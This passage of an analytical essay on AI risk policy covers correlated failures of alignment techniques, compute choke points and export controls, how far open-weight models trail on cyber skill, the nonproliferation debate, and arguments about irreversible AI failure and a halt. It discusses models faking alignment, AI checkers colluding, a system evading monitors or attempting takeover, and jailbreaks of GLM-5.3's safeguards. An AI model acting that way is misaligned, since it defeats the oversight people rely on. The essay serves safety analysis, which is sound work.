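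The remedy for shirking is to make one named person responsible for each layer, even when other layers exist, and another responsible for how the layers fit together. Hong Kong formally had people responsible for individual layers, though some of them signed whatever the firms gave them. Nobody effectively oversaw how the layers fit together.

### Do methods for making AI safe share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to *alignment techniques*, methods that use training or design to make an AI system pursue what people intend. They leave out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which could also be layers. They examine seven techniques:

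- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*. A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes.
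- *Debate*. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge chooses the winner.
- *Representation engineering*. Researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI*. Developers would build a system that explains the world and answers questions, with stated uncertainty, but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
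- *Iterated amplification*. A person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

They then ask which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The technique might be more expensive, or reduce performance more, than developers will accept. AI might become extremely capable or improve in a sudden jump. Models might learn to fake good behaviour early in training (deception), or AI systems meant to check each other might cooperate against people (collusion). Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in many other areas (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. A model might also behave well in training but dangerously in new situations (poor generalisation).

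The table follows Dung and Mai's. "Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique, and an asterisk marks an entry that conflicts with something in their text.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
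| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to their common origin. All three fit the usual way of building a model, training it on a huge amount of text and then adjusting its behaviour, and all three depend on someone or something being able to judge the results. A company that used all three could therefore still have little protection against deception.

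Representation engineering looks like an exception, since Dung and Mai rate it in their table and detailed discussion as low-cost but with only two weaknesses, deception and dangerous generalisation. In their closing discussion, however, they group it with debate as having a moderate cost and say that deception is its only weakness. The discrepancy over weaknesses matters because they recommend combining representation engineering with debate. If the table is right, the two techniques still share dangerous generalisation, a weakness that affects every technique they studied except Scientist AI.

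The entries for iterated amplification are less reliable. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness, but the text says that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting them gives iterated amplification four weaknesses instead of two, so it is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. Unlike the table, the text also counts very high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, because a system without goals might still manipulate people or develop goals as it became more capable. These conflicts don't affect the finding about the three cheap techniques.

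Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They base it on their reading of other research, not on experiments that measure how often techniques fail together. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail against different deceptive models, so using both could still help. The seven conditions may also occur together, which would increase the risk. For example, a sudden jump in capability could make a model better at deception and collusion while its developers were still relying on a weaker model to supervise it.

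Their main advice, which follows from the arithmetic, is that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but for different reasons over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of other techniques. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since private companies are unlikely to accept a large loss of performance. They also want developers to keep some techniques in reserve in case conditions change. If the available techniques turn out to have highly correlated failures, they think developers should proceed more cautiously.

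Common causes of failure can also arise outside any one company. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. For example, a hospital and its backup emergency service might use different software companies without realising that both companies' products are built on the same model.

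Developers could measure some of these overlaps. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attempts to misuse a model. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same attempt 1% of the time. If testers instead find that 6% of attempts get past both, the second filter stops only four of every ten attempts that get past the first. Deception is much harder to measure this way, because a model that hides its behaviour during tests could make every layer look sound at once.

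## Can dangerous AI capabilities be held back at a few points?

If several layers may fail together, it makes sense to look for a choke point first. AI has some good candidates, because few companies can train a frontier model and all of them need scarce chips and very large data centres. But once one model has a dangerous ability, other developers can usually reproduce it more cheaply each year. If one of them publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters), people who want the ability no longer have to train a model themselves.

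### The case for choke points

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of *compute*, the calculation that computer chips perform. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the computing clusters used to train these models may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest details.

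Restricting dangerous AI capabilities looks more like the ozone treaty than a curfew, because governments could regulate a few chip makers and data-centre owners instead of everyone who uses AI. But the five conditions that help a ban succeed apply very differently to training a frontier model than to using one that somebody has already published.

| Condition | Training a frontier model | Running or altering a published model |
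|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Perhaps a dozen or two developers, and fewer chip makers | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| An available substitute | Smaller models, for many jobs | Closed models, for people who can pay and pass any checks |
| Visible violations | A huge data centre is hard to hide | Hardly anyone else can see it |
| Little legitimate need | No | No |
| A step no route can avoid | A great deal of compute | None after the download |

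Frontier training is hard to restrict mainly because the same chips train both dangerous and useful models. A government can't simply ban the chips, as it could white phosphorus, which had few uses that anyone would miss. It has to decide who may have the chips and on what conditions.

### Compute thresholds, export controls and restricted release

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce its risks. Such a rule is useful because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

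Training compute is a poor guide to capability over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and gives it a score of about 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scores about 148. The European threshold would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi K2.5. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to oversee more and more small developers.

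*Export controls* limit who can buy the chips. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has revised the rules several times. Toner thinks such controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of countries or companies that can build a world-class cluster. She told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there has been very little agreement in US policy on which goal the controls serve. She also discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips. A sale of that size could create another place where frontier models can be trained.

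Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models despite export controls on chips. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the same companies might have been closer to the frontier, or ahead of it, with unlimited chips, and we can't observe what would have happened without the controls.

In a *restricted release*, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and decides who may use the model, and for what. OpenAI did this with the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It classified Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. The version OpenAI sells to ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

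Controlling access to a model is more precise than a compute threshold or an export licence because the developer can treat users differently. It can let a bank's security team use the model to look for weaknesses in the bank's software and refuse a stranger the same help. The developer can also watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. These controls depend on nobody stealing the weights and on no other developer publishing a model that is nearly as good.

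OpenAI also has reasons to widen access to its models. On 5 November it announced that select customers could use a model called GPT-6 Cyber and that it was expanding access over time, according to a post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Wider access helps defenders, but someone at each new customer could misuse the model or lose a password.

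### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its previous estimate, from October 2025, as about three months.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier on abilities that matter for a particular risk may be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills directly, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

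The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher one comes from longer simulated attacks. One had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

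AISI also warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its results. A model that is four months behind at breaking into computers could be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, at helping someone make a pathogen. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026.

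Later estimates are similar but don't show a clear trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, on a general index, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a score that a closed model had achieved 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

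Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. If a company keeps its strongest model for itself or a few testers, the real lead is longer than the one he measures. This matters for restricted release, which is meant to create this kind of lead.

A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In a November test by the evaluation company Vals, which Mediafax describes, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated break-ins and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios,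 OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21.

Price is unlikely to deter many attackers, though. In that test, each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

### How long does an advantage in compute last?

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took ten times as much compute as other developers can afford. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the others' budgets stay the same, they will catch up after

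log(10) / log(*r*) years

At a threefold fall each year, the tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years. At a sixfold fall, it lasts about 1.3.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Making the margin ten times larger only doubles the time it lasts, so a government that wants to hold an ability back for decades would have to keep tightening the restriction. If other developers' budgets grow or chips get cheaper, the margin runs out sooner than the table indicates.

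The yearly rate is quite uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3. They studied models up to 2023 and measured how well the models predict text, which may improve at a different rate from skill at hacking or biology.

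Estimates for GPT-3 suggest a similar rate of decline in training costs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. This implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, but that includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods, and Mosaic was advertising a service.

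Catching up can be much quicker. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about one-eleventh of the compute by Epoch's estimates. This comparison could be misleading, because Epoch calls its GPT-5 compute estimate speculative and both scores have wide error ranges. Still, a follower might need less compute than the leader did, because it needs less experimentation to find out what works and may be able to train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*.

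The formula also assumes that everyone has to train their own model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the remaining margin drops to zero that day, and access then depends on who can run the model. Large models still need expensive machines, which people can rent. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

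### Why control weakens as developers multiply

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce the harm from AI. A government or company can change which capabilities exist and who gets them, through training methods, filters, licences or limits on release. Alternatively, society can take the capabilities and their spread as given and reduce the damage, an approach called *societal adaptation*. They compare the two approaches to cutting emissions and building flood defences in climate policy.

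They argue that restricting a fixed level of capability gets harder as training gets cheaper. They cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had been trained with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. Such a rule would apply to more small organisations every year and perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think a rule about the most advanced models at any given time may remain workable, since there will always be only a few.

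As the number of developers grows, their decisions also vary more. Some will leave out safeguards because these can make a product worse, and some countries will let them. A capable model can spread widely if just one developer publishes it, so this will probably happen even if most developers are careful. If each has a 10% chance of publishing one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers, 65% with ten and 95% with 29.

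GLM-5.3 shows how this can happen even when a developer promises to be careful. Its maker, the Chinese company Z.ai, announced in August 2026 that it would delay the public release by about two weeks to strengthen safeguards and would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But AISI also reports that people with access to the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

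Government oversight can miss open-weight models altogether. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, from August 2026, reports that a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Extending the framework to American open-weight models would be easier than extending it to Chinese ones, but people anywhere can download both.

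Developers can also lose control of model weights they meant to restrict. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner accepts that controls can slow the spread of a capability but thinks it is a mistake to try to stop it indefinitely. She distinguishes *frontier targets*, such as the largest training runs, from *fixed-capability targets*, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Restrictions can keep up with the frontier because reaching it always takes the most resources. A fixed capability takes fewer resources over time, so a restriction on it has to cover more and more people.

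She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed like this, which is one reason controls on nuclear material have worked as well as they have.

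Toner instead proposes treating the delay as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might stockpile protective equipment against an epidemic, for example, or help power companies improve their security. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases briefly or by learning earlier which capabilities are coming. Bernardi and colleagues add a repeating cycle for deciding how to adapt.

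Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They consider GLM-5.3 similarly capable, and anyone could download it about five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

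The defenders used those months. A post in Mediafax describes a paper comparing 13 American companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies that didn't. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. The gain was only about 40% against 26 large companies from outside China, which are probably a fairer comparison. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies, so they may already have been better at finding flaws.

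After a software flaw is found, users remain exposed until someone writes a fix and they install it. According to Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already published the fixes in its code, where attackers could use them to find the flaws. A software company may therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as find more flaws.

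Five months may be enough to repair a browser, but probably not to replace old control systems in power stations, and certainly not to develop a vaccine against an unknown disease and build the factories to produce it. Toner herself warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work nearly as well against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

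### The argument over nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Toner's essay is partly a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose a three-part strategy to keep terrorists and other malicious actors away from catastrophic capabilities. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread. Developers would protect the weights of models that people could misuse, and would build in safeguards so that the models don't help attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with competition between great powers separately.

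The case for this strategy is strong up to a point, and Toner agrees with much of it. Capable AI could make it far easier to attack essential services or release a new pathogen, enough people would try, and one success could kill thousands or millions. In the earlier arithmetic, reducing 10,000 possible sources to ten cut the yearly risk from near certainty to 1%. No plausible improvement in hospitals or software would reduce the risk that much by itself, so a restriction that held would be extremely valuable.

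The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that nonproliferation would hold. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", and point out that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it. The damage would be greater if a government had neglected its other defences. They would put the effort into resilience, which for them includes some prevention. Their examples include security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

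Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had responded to their earlier argument that AI is a "normal" technology. Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagrees about safety. AI models can develop new abilities that their developers did not expect, which he thinks makes AI unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. He believes this justifies extraordinary regulations, including preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

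Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures restrict people who haven't harmed anyone, to prevent harm that may never happen, and often bypass the normal democratic process. Because rivals can match a new model within months, a government determined to stop the spread would have to keep tightening its restrictions, perhaps by licensing every release and banning open weights. They also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software. The government eventually abandoned the attempt, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

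Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that society has already coped with software that finds flaws far faster than people can. Such tools have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the older tools mostly found flaws, whereas models like Mythos Preview can also build the attack, which used to take a skilled person. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier change was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

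Their reply addresses the drawbacks of restrictions better than it addresses Thompson's point about unexpected abilities. Defenders can't prepare specifically for an attack that nobody has foreseen, but a delay before every major release gives testers time to find out what the model can do before everyone has it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could help defenders in this way, so the practical disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Toner similarly finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two.

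Resilience also has a political weakness, because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and think the US federal government is bad at this sort of work. A restriction on a few companies is attractive partly because one government can impose it quickly. A restriction that lasts a year is better than a resilience programme that never gets funded.

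Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, offers some early evidence about what happens after a capability spreads. He argues that publishing a model as strong as Mythos Preview would have made cyber incidents more frequent without causing a sudden leap in danger. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of a great change. A wave of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then made him nervous about his view, though he still mostly holds it.

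A few months without a catastrophe can't show whether the spread of GLM-5.3 is safe. Even if its spread had raised the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 10% a year, there would still be about a 97% chance of getting through the first three months without one. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems.

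### Which risks stay in a few places?

Only a few developers build new frontier models, and this will probably remain so while the work needs huge clusters of chips. These developers and their data centres are therefore the right place to control dangers that first appear there, including an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions before release. An international halt to frontier training would also rely on controls there.

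AI systems acting outside human control are a concentrated risk at first. The risk becomes more widely spread as companies give the systems to millions of users, and much more so if somebody publishes the weights of a model that can act dangerously without human help. A developer can switch off a faulty model on its own servers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The ability to carry out *AI-assisted cyberattacks* is already widely spread at the skill level of open-weight models. Restricting new models can't take away those already released, such as GLM-5.3. The more advanced functions that OpenAI and Anthropic give only to selected users are still fairly concentrated, but judging by the recent record, attackers may have something similar within four to seven months. Restricting the release of these functions is worthwhile if defenders use that time.

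*AI-assisted biological attacks* are harder to classify because nobody has published an equally good measure of how far open-weight models trail on the relevant skills. The ability to give advice will probably spread much as other AI abilities do. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which published weights don't supply. Companies that make synthetic DNA may remain a useful choke point after AI models stop being one, provided enough companies screen their orders and attackers can't easily make the DNA themselves.

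## Does the fire comparison hold if one AI failure could be final?

London and Chicago tightened their building rules after great fires because enough people survived to work out what had gone wrong. If an AI failure killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, nobody would be able to fix the rules afterwards.

The most serious objection to using city fires as a guide to AI is that one AI failure could be final. Layered defences may still help, but people would have to build them before the disaster rather than after it.

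### Why learning matters so much

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that people respond to each disaster with reforms that halve the risk. They would suffer about three disasters in a century. If the first disaster from the same hazard is final, there is no chance to reform after it, so the risk stays at 10% a year until it happens, and the chance of surviving the century is about one in 38,000.

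Fire also doesn't look for a way around a brick wall, whereas an AI system that was more capable than its overseers and wanted something they didn't intend might study the defences against it and get around them. Average failure rates would then mean much less. Three independent layers that together let through one attempt in a thousand protect well against accidents, but hardly at all against a system that can work out privately which attempt will succeed.

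This gets worse when a developer runs thousands of copies of the same model, because every copy has the same flaws. If some copies check the others, they could all fail together.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI on getting only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term irretrievability for the problem that one AI failure could be final. He compares it to launching a space probe. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. They had planned for mistakes, but this one destroyed their means of correcting it. Similarly, being able to retrain an AI system or switch it off doesn't help with a failure that disables retraining or the switch.

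Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker AI may not teach us enough, though critics sometimes take him to mean that they teach us nothing. NASA understood the physics of its Mars Observer probe and tested it on the ground, but lost it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in space, which no ground test had reproduced. The difference between testing and use could be greater for AI. A test is safe only if the system can't do catastrophic harm during it, and a capable system may realise this, so good behaviour in the test doesn't show how the system would behave when it could do such harm.

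Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation he helped found, give the fuller case in MIRI's *The Problem*. It concerns *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, and has four main steps:

1. AI progress won't stop at the human level, and may speed up once AI systems improve themselves.
2. A system that can complete long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles.
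3. Current training methods shape how a system behaves without reliably giving it the goals its developers want.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles, take resources they need to live, and win any conflict.

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that it won't destroy us. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

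That figure is a judgement, and it seems to me to depend mostly on the third step. It is fairly clear that training doesn't guarantee the intended goals, but much less clear that nearly all the goals a system might end up with would be lethal. MIRI supports this partly with an analogy to evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but gave them a taste for sugar that now harms them. The analogy makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show how likely the outcome is. The policy doesn't depend on the 90% figure, though, because even a 5% chance of losing everyone would justify a great deal of caution.

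A system attempting a takeover would also be making its first attempt, and could botch it. MIRI answers that the system could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. A failed attempt would protect people only if they then stopped building stronger systems.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In his 2019 *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, representing good or mixed technologies. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own.

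His best-known example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of common materials. If one person in a million would use it, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers. Hospitals and rebuilding would not be enough, because another city would be destroyed before the last one had recovered. Of the risks in earlier sections, an AI-assisted biological attack is the most similar, since many people might attempt one and a single success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

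Bostrom's hypothesis is that devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its present state, in which governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and motives vary so widely that almost any act would appeal to someone. He discusses two remedies: much more thorough policing, which could mean constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global government. He recognises that both could enable tyranny. Enforcing a ban on even one technology would require these measures if its ingredients were in every kitchen.

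Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, rejects the hypothesis on the blog Windows on Theory. He thinks AI systems that follow their instructions will discover dangerous technologies first, leaving time to prepare, as long as they outmatch the systems that don't. He adds that governments proved during the COVID-19 pandemic that they can mobilise quickly and enforce harsh restrictions.

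I find this only partly reassuring. Early discovery helps if a defence can be built, and there may be no defence against Bostrom's kitchen bomb. Governments restricted people's movements in 2020, but only after the virus had spread to many countries, and preventing a first release would have been a different task.

### Could safety measures make the fall worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger argument, which is that safety measures may leave people worse off. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would help her climb higher, so giving it to her means that she falls further. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

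- A safety failure will happen, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

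Safeguards that usually work could still increase expected deaths if they delay the first failure until it would do more harm. Suppose that failure would kill 10,000 people without safeguards, but a million with them if it still happened, because it would come later. The safeguards would reduce expected deaths only if they had a better than 99% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, which would make a final failure much less likely. If each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of a final failure, the chance of getting through ten generations would be 35%. If that 10% halved with every generation, the chance would never fall below about 81%, however many generations followed. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect control is much harder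 to achieve than damage. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

The argument's weaker point is that it considers only the first failure. The philosophers themselves imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first disaster larger, but it still saves lives if the other attacks will happen regardless. They accept this, but reply that nobody can be so sure about AI, and that a disaster in the village might have prompted the town to protect itself.

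Small failures can also prompt people to improve safety, without a disaster that kills 10,000 people. AI companies have had public incidents in which their systems broke rules and nobody was hurt, and some of these led the companies to change what they did. People can learn from near misses if a safeguard reports them as well as stopping disasters, but a safeguard that hides them can delay the lesson until a failure does more harm.

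The argument also applies poorly to measures that don't help the climber go higher. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since she could grab one as she fell. A halt to AI development would be like keeping her off the next stretch of cliff. Their reasoning therefore works best against measures that make developers confident enough to build something more powerful, and it could support a ban as easily as it could count against safety measures.

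### Barak's reply, and the case for increments

On Windows on Theory, however, Barak expects no single moment when AI becomes generally capable. He expects systems to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and companies to adopt them at different speeds. People may recognise the change only afterwards, as economists do with recessions. If he is right, developers will see many failures in moderately dangerous systems before they face extremely dangerous ones.

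Gradual change can still be too fast to counter. In 1940 the German army took days to get through the Ardennes forests, but France could not move enough troops in time. Yudkowsky uses this example to show that many small steps can end in an irreversible defeat.

Barak also argues that the harm a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He agrees that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. But he thinks people could stay safe in a world with many superintelligences if defenders had enough of the computing power, particularly because very large attacks may be disproportionately hard to carry out.

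This depends on the defenders' AI systems continuing to work for them. If most of those systems were copies of a few models with the same flaw, the defenders could lose even a large majority at once.

His emphasis on detection is more persuasive. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time it tries to bypass its safeguards. If nobody notices the failures, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within a thousand attempts. If monitors catch half of the failed attempts, and people shut the system down after the first one caught, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the system can't tell which attempts the monitors will miss, and that somebody acts on the alarm.

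Crawford's case for incremental improvement needs similar assumptions. Small improvements add up if survivable AI failures come first and their lessons still apply to stronger systems. He may well be right for most cyberattacks and many kinds of misuse. But a long record of small, well-managed failures could be misleading for a system that deliberately behaves well until it can win.

### What would a halt need?

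MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and thinks the delay may have to last several generations of researchers. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter in 2025 that also called for a prohibition, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

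Governments would need the means to enforce a ban of this kind. As an immediate priority, MIRI proposes an "off switch", the ability to shut down frontier projects or impose a general ban. This would require governments to identify the developers, track the relevant chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree who gives the order to stop. MIRI points out that an off switch would also be useful in smaller emergencies, which might win it wider support than a full ban.

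These are layers too, and they can fail. Chip records may be wrong, an inspector may miss a building, or a government may hesitate to give the order. A halt also has to remain effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after ten years a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two. This extrapolation is pessimistic, since progress would presumably slow once the largest projects stopped, but it suggests that a halt lasting decades would have to cover research as well as data centres.

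Governments would also need to decide beforehand how to respond to a violation. A diplomatic protest would do little to deter a country from hiding a data centre, while an air strike based on a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers. Cutting off the supply of chips falls between the two in severity, but would not affect chips the violator already has.

There is some evidence that a government can act quickly at home. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. But stopping a company from offering a known product is much easier than finding a secret training run in another country.

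If MIRI is right about the danger, an imperfect halt could still be far better than none, provided any development that gets past it is slow and small in scale. But supporters of a halt can't avoid the problem of imperfect safeguards by choosing one big restriction.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

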